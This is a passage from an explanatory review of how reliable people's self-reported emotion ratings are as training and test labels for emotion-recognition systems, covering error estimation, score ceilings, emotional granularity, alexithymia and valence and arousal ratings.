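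Dejonckheere, Demeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the reliability of single-item momentary affective measurements in experience sampling*, propose two ways around this. The simpler one repeats a question within the same survey. For a week, 91 people received ten phone prompts a day. At each prompt they rated six positive and six negative emotions on sliders from 0 to 100, and the app then asked about one of the emotions again, chosen at random. Only seconds had passed, so the feeling had almost certainly not changed and the researchers could treat any difference as error:

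error variance = average squared difference between the two ratings / 2

The formula divides by two because both ratings contain an error, so their difference has twice the variance of a single error. For example, if three pairs of ratings differ by 8, 8 and 16 points, the squared differences are 64, 64 and 256. Their average is 128, half of that is 64, and the square root gives a typical error of 8 points.

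The other method sends a second survey a short time later. Some feelings will have changed by then, and more so after a longer delay. Dejonckheere and colleagues therefore estimate how large the differences would be with no delay. Suppose the average squared difference is 188 after ten minutes and 248 after twenty. It grows by 60 every ten minutes, so a straight line drawn backwards reaches 128 at zero minutes. Halving this, as before, gives an error variance of 64. The delay makes it harder for people to remember and copy their first answer, but the result depends on whether the line or curve the researchers choose is right for the minutes they didn't measure.

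With these methods, Dejonckheere and colleagues found that the error in people's ratings was almost a tenth of the scale and accounted for about 27% of their variability.

### Twenty-seven per cent of what?

The paper's abstract describes the 27% as a share of total variability, which could include some people being generally happier than others. m-Path's account of the study, *How do you assess the reliability of single-item ratings*, describes it as a share of within-person variance, meaning how much each person's ratings vary around their own average. m-Path is a survey-app company in which Dejonckheere holds shares. Its account also puts the error at about 8 points, which fits the narrower reading. If an error variance of 64 (8 squared) is 27% of the total, the total variance is about 237, which gives a standard deviation of about 15 points. That would be rather small if it also included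 differences between people.

The distinction changes the reliability a developer should assume. Suppose people's averages also differ, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If a developer pools everyone's ratings, the variance rises to about 462, and the same 8-point errors make up only 14% of it. Reliability rises from 0.73 to 0.86, although nobody has answered more carefully, because telling cheerful people from gloomy ones is easier than following one person's mood through the day.

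Slips in placing the slider explain only a small part of the 8 points. In *Accuracy and Consistency of Visual Analog Scales in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Cloos, Siepe and colleagues (2025) asked Norwegian adults to set a slider to exactly 31 in a single attempt. Of those who tried, 87% landed between 30 and 32, and the standard deviation was 3.28 points. That gives a variance of about 11, a sixth of the error variance of 64. People may take less care in an ordinary survey than when aiming at a target, so slips could account for somewhat more. Much of the rest is probably indecision. Leertouwer and Schuurman imagine a man who isn't sure how enthusiastic he feels and would accept any number from 0 to 20. The dataset will record the number he enters as if he had meant exactly that.

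### The same wins and losses, five times over

Researchers can repeat the event that prompts a feeling instead of repeating the question about it. In *Chasing consistency*, Vanhasbroeck, Vanbelle and colleagues (2023) had 1,398 people play an online game. On each turn, players opened one of four doors, won or lost between 10p and 50p, and rated how they felt. The researchers had fixed the outcomes so that the same sequence of 28 wins and losses occurred five times, but the players thought that each turn was a fresh gamble.

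The abstract reports "moderate to good" consistency for quantities that the researchers calculated from a series of ratings, rather than for single ratings. They fitted a small statistical model to each player's 28 ratings and checked whether its results were the same in all five rounds. How strongly a player reacted to winning and losing was quite stable, with a consistency of 0.81 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. The consistency of the model's other results ranged from 0.52 to 0.72.

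Single ratings were less consistent, scoring 0.34 to 0.39 as a measure of how good a player felt in general and 0.46 to 0.58 as a measure of the size of the win or loss. The analysis counted differences in how players react to the same result as error, so these low figures don't mean that most of each rating was noise. If a 50p loss always annoys one player and never bothers another, both may be reporting their feelings accurately.

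Vanhasbroeck and colleagues conclude that at least 16% of the variation in ratings is error. They subtracted their best result, 0.84, from 1. Because that result describes a reaction estimated from 28 ratings, the 16% is a minimum and is not directly comparable with Dejonckheere's 27% for a single rating. Earlier studies of daily life had put the share of error between 10% and 50%.

The researchers also compared six kinds of rating scale. Some players had one slider from negative to positive, others had separate sliders for positive and negative feelings, and others marked a two-dimensional grid. Half of the scales allowed any position, and half allowed only fixed steps. Players found the single slider the easiest and rated it as more accurate than the pair of sliders, but their ratings were hardly any more consistent with it. The main exception was that the pair of sliders separated generally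 happier players from less happy ones better than the grid did. Since the stepped scales had nine positions along each axis, the results may not apply to the five-point scales common in emotion datasets.

Repeating an event, unlike repeating a question, can cause real changes in feeling to be counted as error. A player who loses 30p for the fifth time may be more bored than she was the first time, or still be annoyed about the previous turn. A player who noticed that the outcomes were repeating might also have felt differently about them, but the researchers didn't ask whether anyone had noticed.

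### When ratings are least reliable

Dejonckheere's participants made smaller errors near the ends of the scale, where there is less room to miss. m-Path adds that ratings of negative emotions were often slightly more reliable than ratings of positive ones, because most people in the general population rate negative emotions close to zero most of the time. But smaller errors don't guarantee higher reliability. If someone's anger ratings rarely go above 10, even an error of 3 points is large compared with the changes a system is supposed to detect.

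Conscientiousness, neuroticism and the wish to make a good impression had small and inconsistent effects on how much people's repeated ratings differed.

Studies of patients and students give lower figures, but they measure reliability differently. Song, Howe and Oltmanns (2023), in *Examining the Concurrent and Predictive Validity of Single Items*, analysed ratings from 45 people with depression or generalised anxiety, who answered four surveys a day for 30 days. The researchers estimated each question's reliability from how closely its ratings rose and fell with those of related questions. Within-person reliability was lowest for "angry" (0.26) and highest for "down and depressed" (0.62). Song and colleagues call these estimates conservative because the method counts any change unique to one feeling as unreliability. Anger can rise when worry and fear do not, so its low figure doesn't show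 that patients rate it carelessly.

In the Dutch WARN-D study, students rated ten emotions up to four times a day for 85 days. Castro-Alvarez, Zhou and colleagues, in *Assessing the Internal Consistency Reliability of Ecological Momentary Assessment Measures*, combined the answers into a positive scale and a negative scale. They used two methods on the same answers to estimate the scales' reliability for changes within a person. One gave 0.61 to 0.79, and the other gave 0.43 to 0.68. The negative scale was always more reliable, but it had seven words while the positive scale had three, and longer scales are more reliable because errors cancel out. With the usual correction for length, the first method gives roughly 0.35 per word for both scales among students who answered in English. The figures were lower on both scales for students who answered in Dutch. Students chose their language, so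 the gap could come from the translation or from differences between the students who chose each language.

Some evidence favors estimating reliability from repeated questions rather than from these comparisons between questions. In *Estimating the reliability of emotion measures over very short intervals*, Lowman, Wood and colleagues (2018) tried both approaches on an expanded version of the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule. The estimates from repeated questions were more closely related to other signs of a question's quality.

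A third approach uses a statistical model of how feelings carry over from one survey to the next. Tuerlinckx, Kuppens and colleagues (2025), in *New developments in Experience Sampling Methodology*, report that on the same data the model attributes 30% to 50% of the variability to error, compared with 27% for the repeated question. Leertouwer and Schuurman explain why the model's estimate is probably too high. If a biscuit just before the afternoon survey cheers a man up for ten minutes, the effect is gone by the evening survey, so the model counts it as error. The repeated question can make the error look too small, because some people remember their first answer. The real figure may well lie between the two.

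### The highest score a perfect system could get

Even a system that predicted everyone's true score exactly would not match their ratings perfectly. The ratings have a reliability of 0.73, so they contain random errors that the system cannot predict.

To keep the numbers simple, let the observed ratings have a variance of 100, with 73 from true scores and 27 from error. The correlation between the system's output and the ratings is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The errors are unrelated to the true scores, so the covariance is just the variance of the true scores, 73. The standard deviations are √73 and √100, or 8.54 and 10:

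correlation = 73 / (8.54 × 10) = 0.85

In general, the ceiling is the square root of the reliability. The CCC comes out slightly lower because it also penalises differences in spread:

CCC = 2 × 73 / (73 + 100) = 0.84

The errors make the ratings more spread out than the true scores. The system could therefore raise its CCC to 0.85 by exaggerating all its answers by 17%, which would match their spread to that of the ratings but make them less accurate descriptions of the feelings.

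Averaging several ratings of the same moment raises the ceiling. With two ratings, the error variance halves from 27 to 13.5, reliability rises to 73/86.5 = 0.84, and the ceiling, which is the square root of reliability, rises to 0.92.

| Ratings averaged | Reliability of the average | Perfect system's correlation | Perfect system's CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
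| 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

*SCRIBE* (2026) applies the same square-root rule to ratings of meaning, and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies it to ratings of how authentic images look. The second paper also accounts for models that change from one training run to the next. It measures a model's reliability as the agreement between ten trained versions, then multiplies this by the human reliability before taking the square root. With a human reliability of 0.73 and a model reliability of 0.90, the ceiling would be 0.81.

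Averaging ratings from many people can make up for the noise in each one. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) used ratings of how safe streets looked in photographs. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138, which put a ceiling of 0.37 on the correlation a system could be expected to reach with it. The ceiling rose to 0.78 with ten ratings per image and 0.87 with twenty. A developer who wants observer labels for emotion can also hire twenty observers, but only the person who had a feeling can report it, and asking her twenty times would not produce twenty independent answers. Self-reports will therefore often have a lower ceiling than averaged observer labels, so a system's scores against the two are not directly comparable.

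### Using the ceiling

Random error in the test labels makes a system look less accurate than it is. A developer can correct for this by dividing the system's score by the ceiling. If the system's output correlates with single self-ratings at 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.85, its estimated correlation with the true scores is 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71.

The ceiling for a perfect system is higher than the agreement between two sets of ratings. Two ratings of the same moment correlate at 0.73 on average, since both contain errors. A perfect system would reach 0.85 because only the ratings it is compared with contain errors. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), which tested how well AI models predict viewers' emotional reactions to pictures, takes agreement between two halves of the viewers as the limit for any model, which is too low. For arousal in one picture set, that agreement was 0.69. The square-root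 rule gives a limit of about 0.90, after adjusting for the full group being twice the size of each half. The best model reached only 56% to 68% of the paper's limits for arousal, so its real shortfall is larger than those percentages suggest.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) also warns against treating agreement between annotators as an upper bound. It adds that using the same few annotations to calculate the ceiling and to score the system can produce apparently superhuman results. A score above the ceiling is therefore a reason to check the calculation.

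The figures of 0.85 and 0.84 also rest on several assumptions:

- **The errors are random.** They must be unrelated to the true scores and to anything the system can detect. If a slider starts at 50 and tired people leave it near there, a system that recognises tiredness can predict part of the "error".
- **The reliability fits the test.** The 0.73 comes from one person's ups and downs on a slider in daily life. In the example of pooled ratings, with a reliability of 0.86, the ceiling on the correlation would be 0.93. If the true share of error were 50%, as in the most pessimistic of the model-based estimates, it would be 0.71.
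- **The labels are numbers.** The derivation doesn't apply to the percentage of clips that a system labels correctly as "angry" or "sad", which needs a different calculation.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Suppose the presenter sets her anxiety slider to 62, although anything from 55 to 75 would have seemed right to her. When the same question appears half a minute later, she remembers her answer and enters it again because she doesn't want to look careless. The difference is zero, so the method records no error despite her uncertainty. If enough people do this, both reliability and the ceiling will look higher than they are. Averaging her two answers wouldn't help either, because the second is a copy of the first.

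Showing people their last rating while they enter the next one can also help. In a design described by m-Path, ratings made this way contained less measurement error and better predicted personality traits such as neuroticism. This suggests that people weren't merely copying their old answers.

Systematic error is harder to deal with, because no amount of repetition reveals it. If the presenter always reports 10 points less anxiety than she feels, her two ratings are:

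first rating = feeling − 10 + first error

second rating = feeling − 10 + second error

If a presenter rates the same feeling twice and understates it by 10 points each time, subtracting one rating from the other removes both the feeling and the understatement, leaving only the random errors. Dejonckheere's methods use such differences, so they would estimate the same reliability for her ratings whether or not she was candid.

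People seem to use rating scales in stable but different ways. Cloos and colleagues asked which point on a happiness slider from 0 to 100 meant "neutral". About 82% chose a number within 5 points of the middle. Among the others, people who had given higher happiness ratings over the previous month tended to put neutral higher. A rating of 65 might consistently mean "nothing special" to one of them and "fairly happy" to someone else. Before and after that month, the same participants estimated how happy or sad they would feel in situations such as losing their wallet. Their typical answers moved by no more than 5 points, which shows that they used the slider consistently, but not that they would actually feel that way. *Affect dynamics or response bias* (2025) examines another habit, a preference for the ends of the scale, which can make a person's emotions look more changeable than they are.

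A consistent bias like this can lower a perfect system's CCC more than random error does. Suppose a person's ratings have the variance of 237 and error variance of 64 from the earlier example, and she always rates her feelings 10 points too low. A system that predicted her feelings exactly would still correlate with her ratings at 0.85, but its CCC would fall from 0.84 to 0.68.

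## Telling similar feelings apart

Psychologists use the term emotional granularity, or emotion differentiation, for how finely a person distinguishes similar feelings when reporting them. After two bad days at work, a person with high granularity may report anger about the first and sadness about the second, while a colleague with low granularity reports a good deal of both each time. This matters for emotion recognition because systems learn to tell "angry" from "sad" using reports from people who may not have distinguished the two.

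Barrett first described the difference in the 1990s, after asking people to rate lists of emotion words repeatedly in daily life. Some people's ratings of unpleasant feelings rose and fell together, so whenever they reported sadness they also reported anxiety and anger. Others often reported one without the rest. *Feelings or Words* (2004) explains this in terms of valence and arousal. Sadness and anxiety are both unpleasant, but anxiety is high in arousal and sadness is low. Someone will therefore give the two words similar ratings if she attends only to how unpleasant she feels, and not also to how activated she feels.

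### How researchers compute granularity

Researchers ask a person to rate several unpleasant emotions, or several pleasant ones, on many occasions, then calculate how closely the ratings rise and fall together. In this invented example, Ana and Ben rate their anger and sadness from 1 to 5 on five evenings.

| Evening | Ana: anger | Ana: sadness | Ben: anger | Ben: sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
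| Tuesday | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Thursday | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Friday | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Ben gives the same anger ratings as Ana. Her sadness rises and falls with her anger, but his varies separately. On Monday he is sad and not angry, and on Friday he is fairly angry and not sad.

The usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which statisticians developed to check whether several judges agree about the same things. Here, the emotion words take the place of the judges. Erbas, Kalokerinos and colleagues, in *Momentary Emotion Differentiation*, note that the common version is identical to Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well the questions on a test hang together. For J emotion words, the formula is:

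ICC = J / (J − 1) × (1 − sum of the words' variances / variance of the daily totals)

Anger and sadness each have a variance of 2.5 for both people, so the two variances add up to 5. Ana's daily totals are 3, 8, 3, 10 and 6, which have a variance of 9.5. Ben's are 5, 9, 4, 8 and 4, which have a variance of 5.5.

Ana: 2 × (1 − 5/9.5) = 0.95

Ben: 2 × (1 − 5/5.5) = 0.18

A high ICC means that a person uses the words almost interchangeably, so Ben has the higher granularity. Many researchers reverse the scale so that high numbers mean high granularity, which makes published figures easy to misread. They also calculate the index separately for positive and negative emotions.

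The result depends on the length of the word list. Ben's anger and sadness correlate at 0.1. If he rated ten negative words instead of two, and every pair correlated at 0.1, his ICC would be 0.53, even though he would distinguish each pair of feelings just as well. The single-rating version of the ICC would stay at 0.1.

### Why ratings might move together

The ICC can't distinguish a person who has two clear feelings at once from a person who has one vague feeling, so Ana's 0.95 doesn't show that she can't tell anger from sadness. She may be going through a divorce in which every letter from the lawyer makes her both angry and sad, even though she knows exactly which feeling is which. Ben may simply face events that make him angry or sad, but not both.

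A less obvious problem is that quiet days can make people seem worse at telling feelings apart. Suppose Ben has five more evenings on which he feels neither angry nor sad, and correctly gives both words a 1. Because his two ratings agree perfectly on those evenings, his ICC rises from 0.18 to 0.71, which makes him appear much less able to distinguish anger from sadness.

Lane and Trull (2022), in *Operationalizing undifferentiated affect*, show how common this is. They analysed 19,318 phone surveys from 131 outpatients with borderline personality disorder or depression, who rated 17 negative words up to six times a day for about four weeks. Patients gave all 17 words the same rating in 3,638 surveys, and in 3,533 of those it was the lowest rating on the scale. Lane and Trull calculated granularity for each survey and averaged it for each patient. These averages correlated with the usual index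 at 0.73 when they treated identical ratings as a complete failure to differentiate, as the usual index in effect does. The correlation fell to 0.03 when they instead treated a full set of lowest ratings as a clear report of feeling none of these things. The problem is probably worse in the general population, because most people have fewer negative feelings than these patients did.

The way people answer can also make their ratings of different feelings correlate. Barrett (1996) found that the wish to look good affects people's mood ratings, although the ratings still partly reflect how they feel. If someone plays down every negative feeling at work and is franker at home, her ratings of those feelings will rise and fall together even if the feelings themselves do not.

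Random error has the opposite effect and makes people look more discerning than they are. Lane and Trull put the reliability of single words for tracking moment-to-moment changes at 0.52. If a patient's true anger and sadness correlated at 0.9, independent errors at that reliability would cut the observed correlation to 0.9 × 0.52, or 0.47. Her ICC across the two words would then be 0.64 instead of 0.95. So a careless participant can get a better granularity score than a careful one.

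### Feelings or words?

Another possibility is that people differ in what they take the words to mean. If "nervous" and "sad" are near-synonyms to Ana, her ratings of them will move together even if she experiences two distinct feelings. Barrett tested this with 53 students, who rated their current feelings three times a day for 60 days. Before and after this period, the students also judged how similar 16 emotion words were, pair by pair. Barrett used these judgements to estimate how much weight each student gave to valence and to arousal in the meanings of the words, then compared those weights with how strongly the student's daily ratings reflected valence and arousal.

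For arousal, the two were related, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.47. Students who saw "nervous" and "sad" as very different in meaning because only one involves high arousal also tended to rate the two feelings differently. For valence, the correlations were only 0.15 to 0.24, and none was statistically significant. Barrett concludes that people's understanding of the words explains part of the difference in arousal but not the difference in valence.

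The correlation of 0.47 for arousal accounts for only 22% of the variation, so feelings could still explain much of the rest. The result for valence is weaker evidence than it looks, because students' valence weights were less stable over the 60 days than their arousal weights (0.51 against 0.74), and unstable measurements make real relationships harder to detect. Barrett cites better, independent evidence that the ratings reflect feelings. In earlier work, people who were more sensitive to signals from their own bodies also put more information about arousal into their reports.

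### Is it an ability?

People who distinguish their negative feelings well do not necessarily distinguish their positive ones well. In *The Role of Interoceptive Sensibility and Emotional Conceptualization* (2021), participants reconstructed their day and rated their feelings during each event. Their granularity for positive words and for negative words correlated at 0.13, which was not significant. Erbas and colleagues also report that the two are generally unrelated. Researchers often call granularity a skill, but these results count against a single general skill. They count equally against the idea that the index mostly measures a general habit of using the scale, since either one should affect both sets of words.

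*Executive Functions and Emotional Granularity* (2025) tested whether granularity is linked to executive functions, the mental abilities people use to hold information in mind and resist distraction. It found no evidence that people with better executive functions have higher granularity. There could still be a skill with emotion words that doesn't depend on these abilities.

### Practice and stress

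If granularity is a skill, it should improve with practice, such as answering a researcher's questions several times a day. Hoemann, Barrett and Quigley (2021), in *Emotional Granularity Increases With Intensive Ambulatory Assessment*, followed 50 healthy adults through about 14 days of reporting, spread over three to four weeks. Participants wore heart monitors, and a phone app prompted them mainly when their heart rate changed while they were not moving. They answered about nine prompts a day, and each evening they rated 18 emotions for each of those moments.

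Granularity rose on average for both positive and negative emotions, though it fell for some people. The effect size, which is the average trend divided by the spread of trends between people, was medium for positive emotions (0.50) and smaller for negative ones (0.32). An earlier study of 55 people with depression also found that granularity improved with repeated reporting, although the change for positive emotions was not significant.

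It is less clear that practice caused the rise, because Hoemann and colleagues had no comparison group that didn't report its feelings. If practice were the cause, people who answered more prompts should have improved more. They did for positive emotions, but for negative emotions they improved less or got worse. Boredom could also explain the rise, because participants who paid less attention as the weeks went by would have made more random errors, which look like granularity. Many participants said they felt more aware of their emotions afterwards. This is encouraging, but they may have said so because researchers had just spent weeks asking about their emotions.

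Granularity also changes from day to day. Koval, Pe, Kuppens and colleagues found that people differentiated their negative emotions less on more stressful days. The presenter's labels may therefore be coarser in the week of a product launch than in a quiet month, although the launch may also give her several unpleasant feelings at once.

### How far the index itself can be trusted

Researchers who calculate granularity have to make choices that sound minor, such as whether to include people who skipped half the surveys, or evenings without any negative emotion. They also have to decide how to handle a negative ICC, which can arise when someone is angry only when he isn't sad. Some exclude that person because they consider the value statistically impossible, while others treat him as excellent at telling his emotions apart.

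Ecker, Ottenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Procedure Matter*, combined six such choices into 192 defensible ways of calculating granularity for negative emotions. They applied all 192 to three German data sets of 163 to 406 people to test whether people with higher granularity are less depressed, as earlier studies had often found. In one data set, the correlation between granularity and depression ranged from −0.53 to −0.08, depending on the calculation. In another, it ranged from −0.13 to 0.04 and was significant in only 15 of the 192 versions. The link was not robust in any of the three data sets.

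The evidence was stronger for a second expected benefit, that stress worsens mood less in people with high granularity. This effect was significant in all 192 versions in one data set, but not in the other two. Ecker and colleagues warn against counting the versions like votes, since they overlap heavily and some may be better than others. They also note that researchers still don't know how many occasions a reliable index requires.

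Lane and Trull show that the result also depends on the statistical model. The usual index averaged 0.71 among their patients. It fell to 0.55 when they allowed for factors such as bad days and rarely endorsed words, and measured only whether patients distinguished fear, hostility and sadness as groups of words. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because telling these groups apart is easier than telling "scared" from "frightened". The broader distinction is usually the relevant one for developers, because few emotion datasets separate "scared" from "frightened".

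Granularity scores are therefore good evidence that people differ in how they use emotion words in their ratings, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular person can tell two feelings apart. A developer who removed everyone with a high ICC from a dataset would lose some people who had reported their feelings accurately.

### Alexithymia

In the early 1970s, the psychiatrists John Nemiah and Peter Sifneos introduced the idea of alexithymia, a marked difficulty in identifying and describing one's feelings. The name is Greek for roughly "no words for feelings". People with alexithymia do have emotions, and may cry or lose their temper. Sifneos had noticed that such patients often mentioned anxiety or depression but could describe it in little more than a few words, such as "happy" or "unhappy".

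Researchers usually measure alexithymia with a questionnaire. The best known is the 20-item Toronto Alexithymia Scale, which covers difficulty identifying feelings, difficulty describing them, and a tendency to focus on outside events instead of feelings. The newer Perth Alexithymia Questionnaire covers the same three areas but has separate questions about positive and negative emotions. People typically report more difficulty with the negative ones.

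About 5% of the general population have alexithymia, and estimates are generally below 10%. The figure is about 50% among autistic people and 42% among people with post-traumatic stress disorder. These numbers depend on the cutoff researchers use. In a 2004 study using the Toronto scale, 85% of autistic adults and 17% of a comparison group were classed as at least "impaired", while almost half of the autistic adults and none of the comparison group were classed as severely impaired. Since about half of autistic people don't have alexithymia, an autism diagnosis is a poor reason to distrust how someone labels their feelings.

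Researchers can't check the labels that people with alexithymia give against the feelings themselves, so one way to assess their accuracy is to see whether these people also have low granularity. Measures of alexithymia and granularity agree only loosely, although Hoemann and colleagues treat alexithymia as equivalent to very low granularity. In two samples, people who reported more difficulty identifying their feelings had lower granularity for negative emotions, with low to moderate correlations. Difficulty describing feelings was related to granularity in only one of the two. Another study found no relation between granularity and how clear people were about their feelings.

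Given the doubts about the index, we would expect a loose link even if alexithymia severely affected people's reports. The link also doesn't show how often someone with alexithymia calls anger sadness. Sifneos's observation suggests that their answers about valence may be more useful than their choice of category, because "unhappy" correctly describes an unpleasant feeling. Arousal may be harder for them to report, because they can have trouble telling an emotion from a bodily sensation. A man whose heart pounds with fear before an interview may report that he feels ill, and tick "neutral" when the form offers only emotions.

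### Reporting that you can't report

The questionnaires ask people to judge how well they know their own feelings, and people who don't know them well may be poor judges of this. A man who calls every unpleasant feeling "tired", and has never wondered whether it might be something else, could truthfully say that he is seldom confused about his emotions, which would give him a low alexithymia score. A woman who thinks hard about whether she is envious or merely disappointed might say that she is often confused, and get a higher score.

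The problem is less serious than it sounds, because people can know they have a difficulty without being able to overcome it. People who can't read small print can usually tell you so. Someone with alexithymia may have noticed over many years that friends describe their moods in detail and that he has nothing to say when a partner asks what's wrong. He can know this without knowing what he feels this afternoon. The questionnaires should therefore work best for people who have noticed their difficulty and worst for those who have not.

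The Toronto scale also partly measures how distressed people currently are. Distress can make feelings more confusing, but it can also make people more negative about themselves in general. Interviews and ratings by other people avoid some of these problems, but researchers seldom use them because they take so long.

### When people mean different things by a word

Even people who know exactly what they feel may use words differently. Barrett's example is "tired", which can mean sleepy, worn out or fed up, as in "I am tired of this". Feeling sleepy is mostly low arousal, while feeling fed up is mostly displeasure. A developer who sees only the label can't tell which meaning the person intended.

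These differences partly reflect how people understand the words. In Barrett's study of 53 students, the weight that people gave to arousal when judging the words ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, on a scale from 0 (no part) to 1 (very important). The weights for valence ranged from 0.27 to 0.75. The students' arousal weights were fairly stable, so someone who thinks of "nervous" mainly as an activated state will probably still do so two months later.

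Languages also divide feelings differently. German speakers use "Angst" for much of what English speakers divide into fear and anxiety, and Spanish speakers can use "vergüenza" for both shame and embarrassment. A developer who pools labels from several countries could easily match words that don't cover the same feelings. Researchers sometimes merge or split such feelings too. In one of the data sets that Ecker and colleagues analysed, participants rated embarrassment and shame as a single item, while in another they rated "ashamed", "humiliated" and "disgraced" separately.

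Valence and arousal probably translate better than words for specific emotions. Barrett cites studies in many cultures in which people's judgements of emotion words fell along these two dimensions. Developers can therefore compare valence and arousal when two languages divide up anger or shame differently, although people in different cultures may not use a valence scale in the same way. Inventing precise technical terms would not help much, since the people supplying the labels would still have to understand them through ordinary words.

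### What this does to the labels

Each of these problems damages labels by leading people to use different words for the same state, the same word for different states, or both.

| Problem | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Low granularity | Feels bad in the same way on two days, ticks "angry" on one and "sad" on the other | Different words for the same state |
| Two feelings, one box | Is both angry and sad each time, but the form allows one answer and the choice varies | Different words for the same state |
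| Alexithymia | Ticks "neutral" when calm and also when afraid | Same word for different states |
| Personal meanings | One person ticks "tired" when sleepy, another when fed up | Same word for different states |
| Language | "Angst" covers both dread of an exam and fear of a dog | Same word for different states |
| Translation | Two people feel the same, but a translator turns one's "Angst" into "fear" while the other writes "anxiety" | Different words for the same state |

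When people use different words for the same state, they limit how well a system can score. If Ana picks "angry" or "sad" at random whenever she feels bad, and nothing in her voice indicates which one she will choose, no system can match more than about half of those labels in the long run. A developer will at least notice that the system often confuses anger with sadness, and can merge the two categories or predict valence instead.

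When people use the same word for different states, the problem is harder to notice because it may not lower the system's score. Suppose a system is trained on recordings of some people who are sleepy and others who are fed up, all of whom labelled themselves "tired". It can learn to output "tired" for both groups and match every label, so the developer would see a perfect score even though the system never had to distinguish the two states.

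## Which emotions and intensities people label well

People are best at reporting whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. They have more trouble reporting how activated they are and choosing among several unpleasant emotions. Any finer ranking depends on how accuracy is measured. "Angry" was the least reliable word among Song and colleagues' patients, with a reliability of 0.26. But in an experiment with real money, described below, anger matched what had just happened to people more closely than any other emotion the researchers analysed.

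Self-reports can be judged by their repeatability, their fit with the situation, or their fit with later behaviour, but few studies use more than one of these measures. Song and colleagues' figure roughly measures repeatability, while the money experiment tested fit with the situation. Repeatability figures for single emotions are scarce because, as *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* notes, applied studies seldom report reliability. Lowman and colleagues, however, give a reliability estimate for each word in the expanded Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, which other researchers can use to correct results based on one word.

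### Valence and arousal

People rate valence fairly consistently. In *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, people rated their current mood on four seven-point scales, such as one from "very unwell" to "very well", and the average of the four had a within-person reliability of 0.91. The usual correction for length gives about 0.72 for a single scale, roughly twice the 0.35 per emotion word in the WARN-D study. Part of the difference arises because the four mood scales measure nearly the same thing, while the WARN-D words covered feelings that need not rise and fall together. There seems to be no good study in which people rated both valence and arousal twice at the same moment, so nobody knows which has the larger random error.

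General questions about how positive or negative people feel reflect their situation at least as well as specific emotion words do. Cloos, Ceulemans and Kuppens (2022), in *Development, Validation, and Comparison of Self-Report Measures for Positive and Negative Affect*, prompted 153 people ten times a day for two weeks. Each time, they rated 22 specific feelings, such as "angry" and "guilty", and answered six general questions. They then rated the intensity of the most positive and most negative events since the last prompt. Event intensity explained 7% to 19% of the variation in people's feelings over time, depending on the measure, and the specific words were no more sensitive to events than the general questions.

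Those percentages look low partly because a good part of these ups and downs is random error, and partly because feelings often aren't caused by a recent event. They could still be too high. People rated the events right after rating their feelings, so someone in a bad mood might have remembered a minor annoyance as a serious one.

Arousal is harder for laypeople to rate. Larradet and colleagues point out that most people don't know the concept. We are used to saying whether we feel good or bad, but we are rarely asked how activated we feel. The scale also combines feelings that can vary separately. In *How Are You Feeling?*, Kron, Goldstein and colleagues (2013) told participants that the high end covered feeling excited, jittery and wide awake, and the low end covered feeling relaxed, sleepy and bored. A presenter who slept badly and is nervous about her talk could feel sleepy and jittery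 at once.

The map mentioned at the start, whose centre people misread as no arousal, comes from a field study called *Out of the Lab and into the Fray*. Healey, Nachman and colleagues had 19 people wear heart-rate, skin-conductance and activity sensors every day for five days and log their feelings on a phone. The study produced about 900 hours of sensor data.

Suppose the arousal axis runs from −4 (calm) to +4 (highly activated), and the presenter uses only the upper half. She marks 0 instead of −4 when she is calm, +2 instead of 0 when she is moderately activated, and +4, correctly, when she is frantic. Her marks still rise and fall in the right order, and she would give the same ones if asked again, so neither a correlation nor a repeated question would expose the mistake. But someone who uses the whole axis marks 0 for medium arousal, not calm, so a system trained on both people's labels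 would get contradictory examples.

The misreading can't fully explain the poor labels in that study, because participants' valence ratings didn't correlate with their written comments either.

Margaret Morris, one of Healey's co-authors, worked on a similar touchscreen map. In Quantified Self's *Margaret Morris* (2009), she explains that field studies led to renaming the vertical axis from "arousal" to "energy", which made the map more intuitive. The new name may also have changed the question slightly, because someone lying awake with worry has high arousal but might well say she has no energy.

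Even people who understand the arousal scale may use it to report the combined strength of their pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Kron and colleagues showed 72 emotional pictures to 30 students. For half of the pictures, each student rated arousal on one scale and valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, on another. For the other half, the student rated pleasant and unpleasant feelings on separate scales from 0 to 8. The researchers averaged the ratings for each picture. Arousal ratings barely correlated with valence ratings (−0.13) but correlated strongly with the sum of the pleasant and unpleasant ratings (0.75). The sum also correlated with skin conductance about as well as the arousal ratings did (0.46 and 0.47).

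So when the students rated their arousal, they may largely have been reporting how strongly they felt, regardless of whether the feeling was good or bad. If so, a system trained on such ratings would learn to detect strength of feeling rather than arousal. But looking at a picture for six seconds is unlikely to produce quiet, intense sadness, where strength and arousal differ most clearly. People might use the arousal scale differently for feelings like that.

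### Predicting which word someone will choose

*Human Emotion Experiences Can Be Predicted on Theoretical Grounds* (Scherer and Meuleman, 2013), the largest comparison of specific emotions, tested how well people's emotion labels fit the situation. It started from appraisal theory, which holds that people's emotions depend on how they judge events. Visitors to a website described an event that had caused an emotion and chose one or two labels from a list of 13. They then answered 25 questions about how they had judged the event, such as how sudden it was, whether somebody had caused it on purpose and how much power they had over it.

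A program compared these answers with a profile for each emotion, which the researchers had derived from the theory in advance. In the profile for rage, another person deliberately gets in the way, and the angry person has a lot of power to respond and can adjust well to the outcome. In the profile for fear, the person has very little power and adjusts poorly. The program added up the differences between the answers and each profile, weighting some questions more than others, and chose the emotion with the smallest total.

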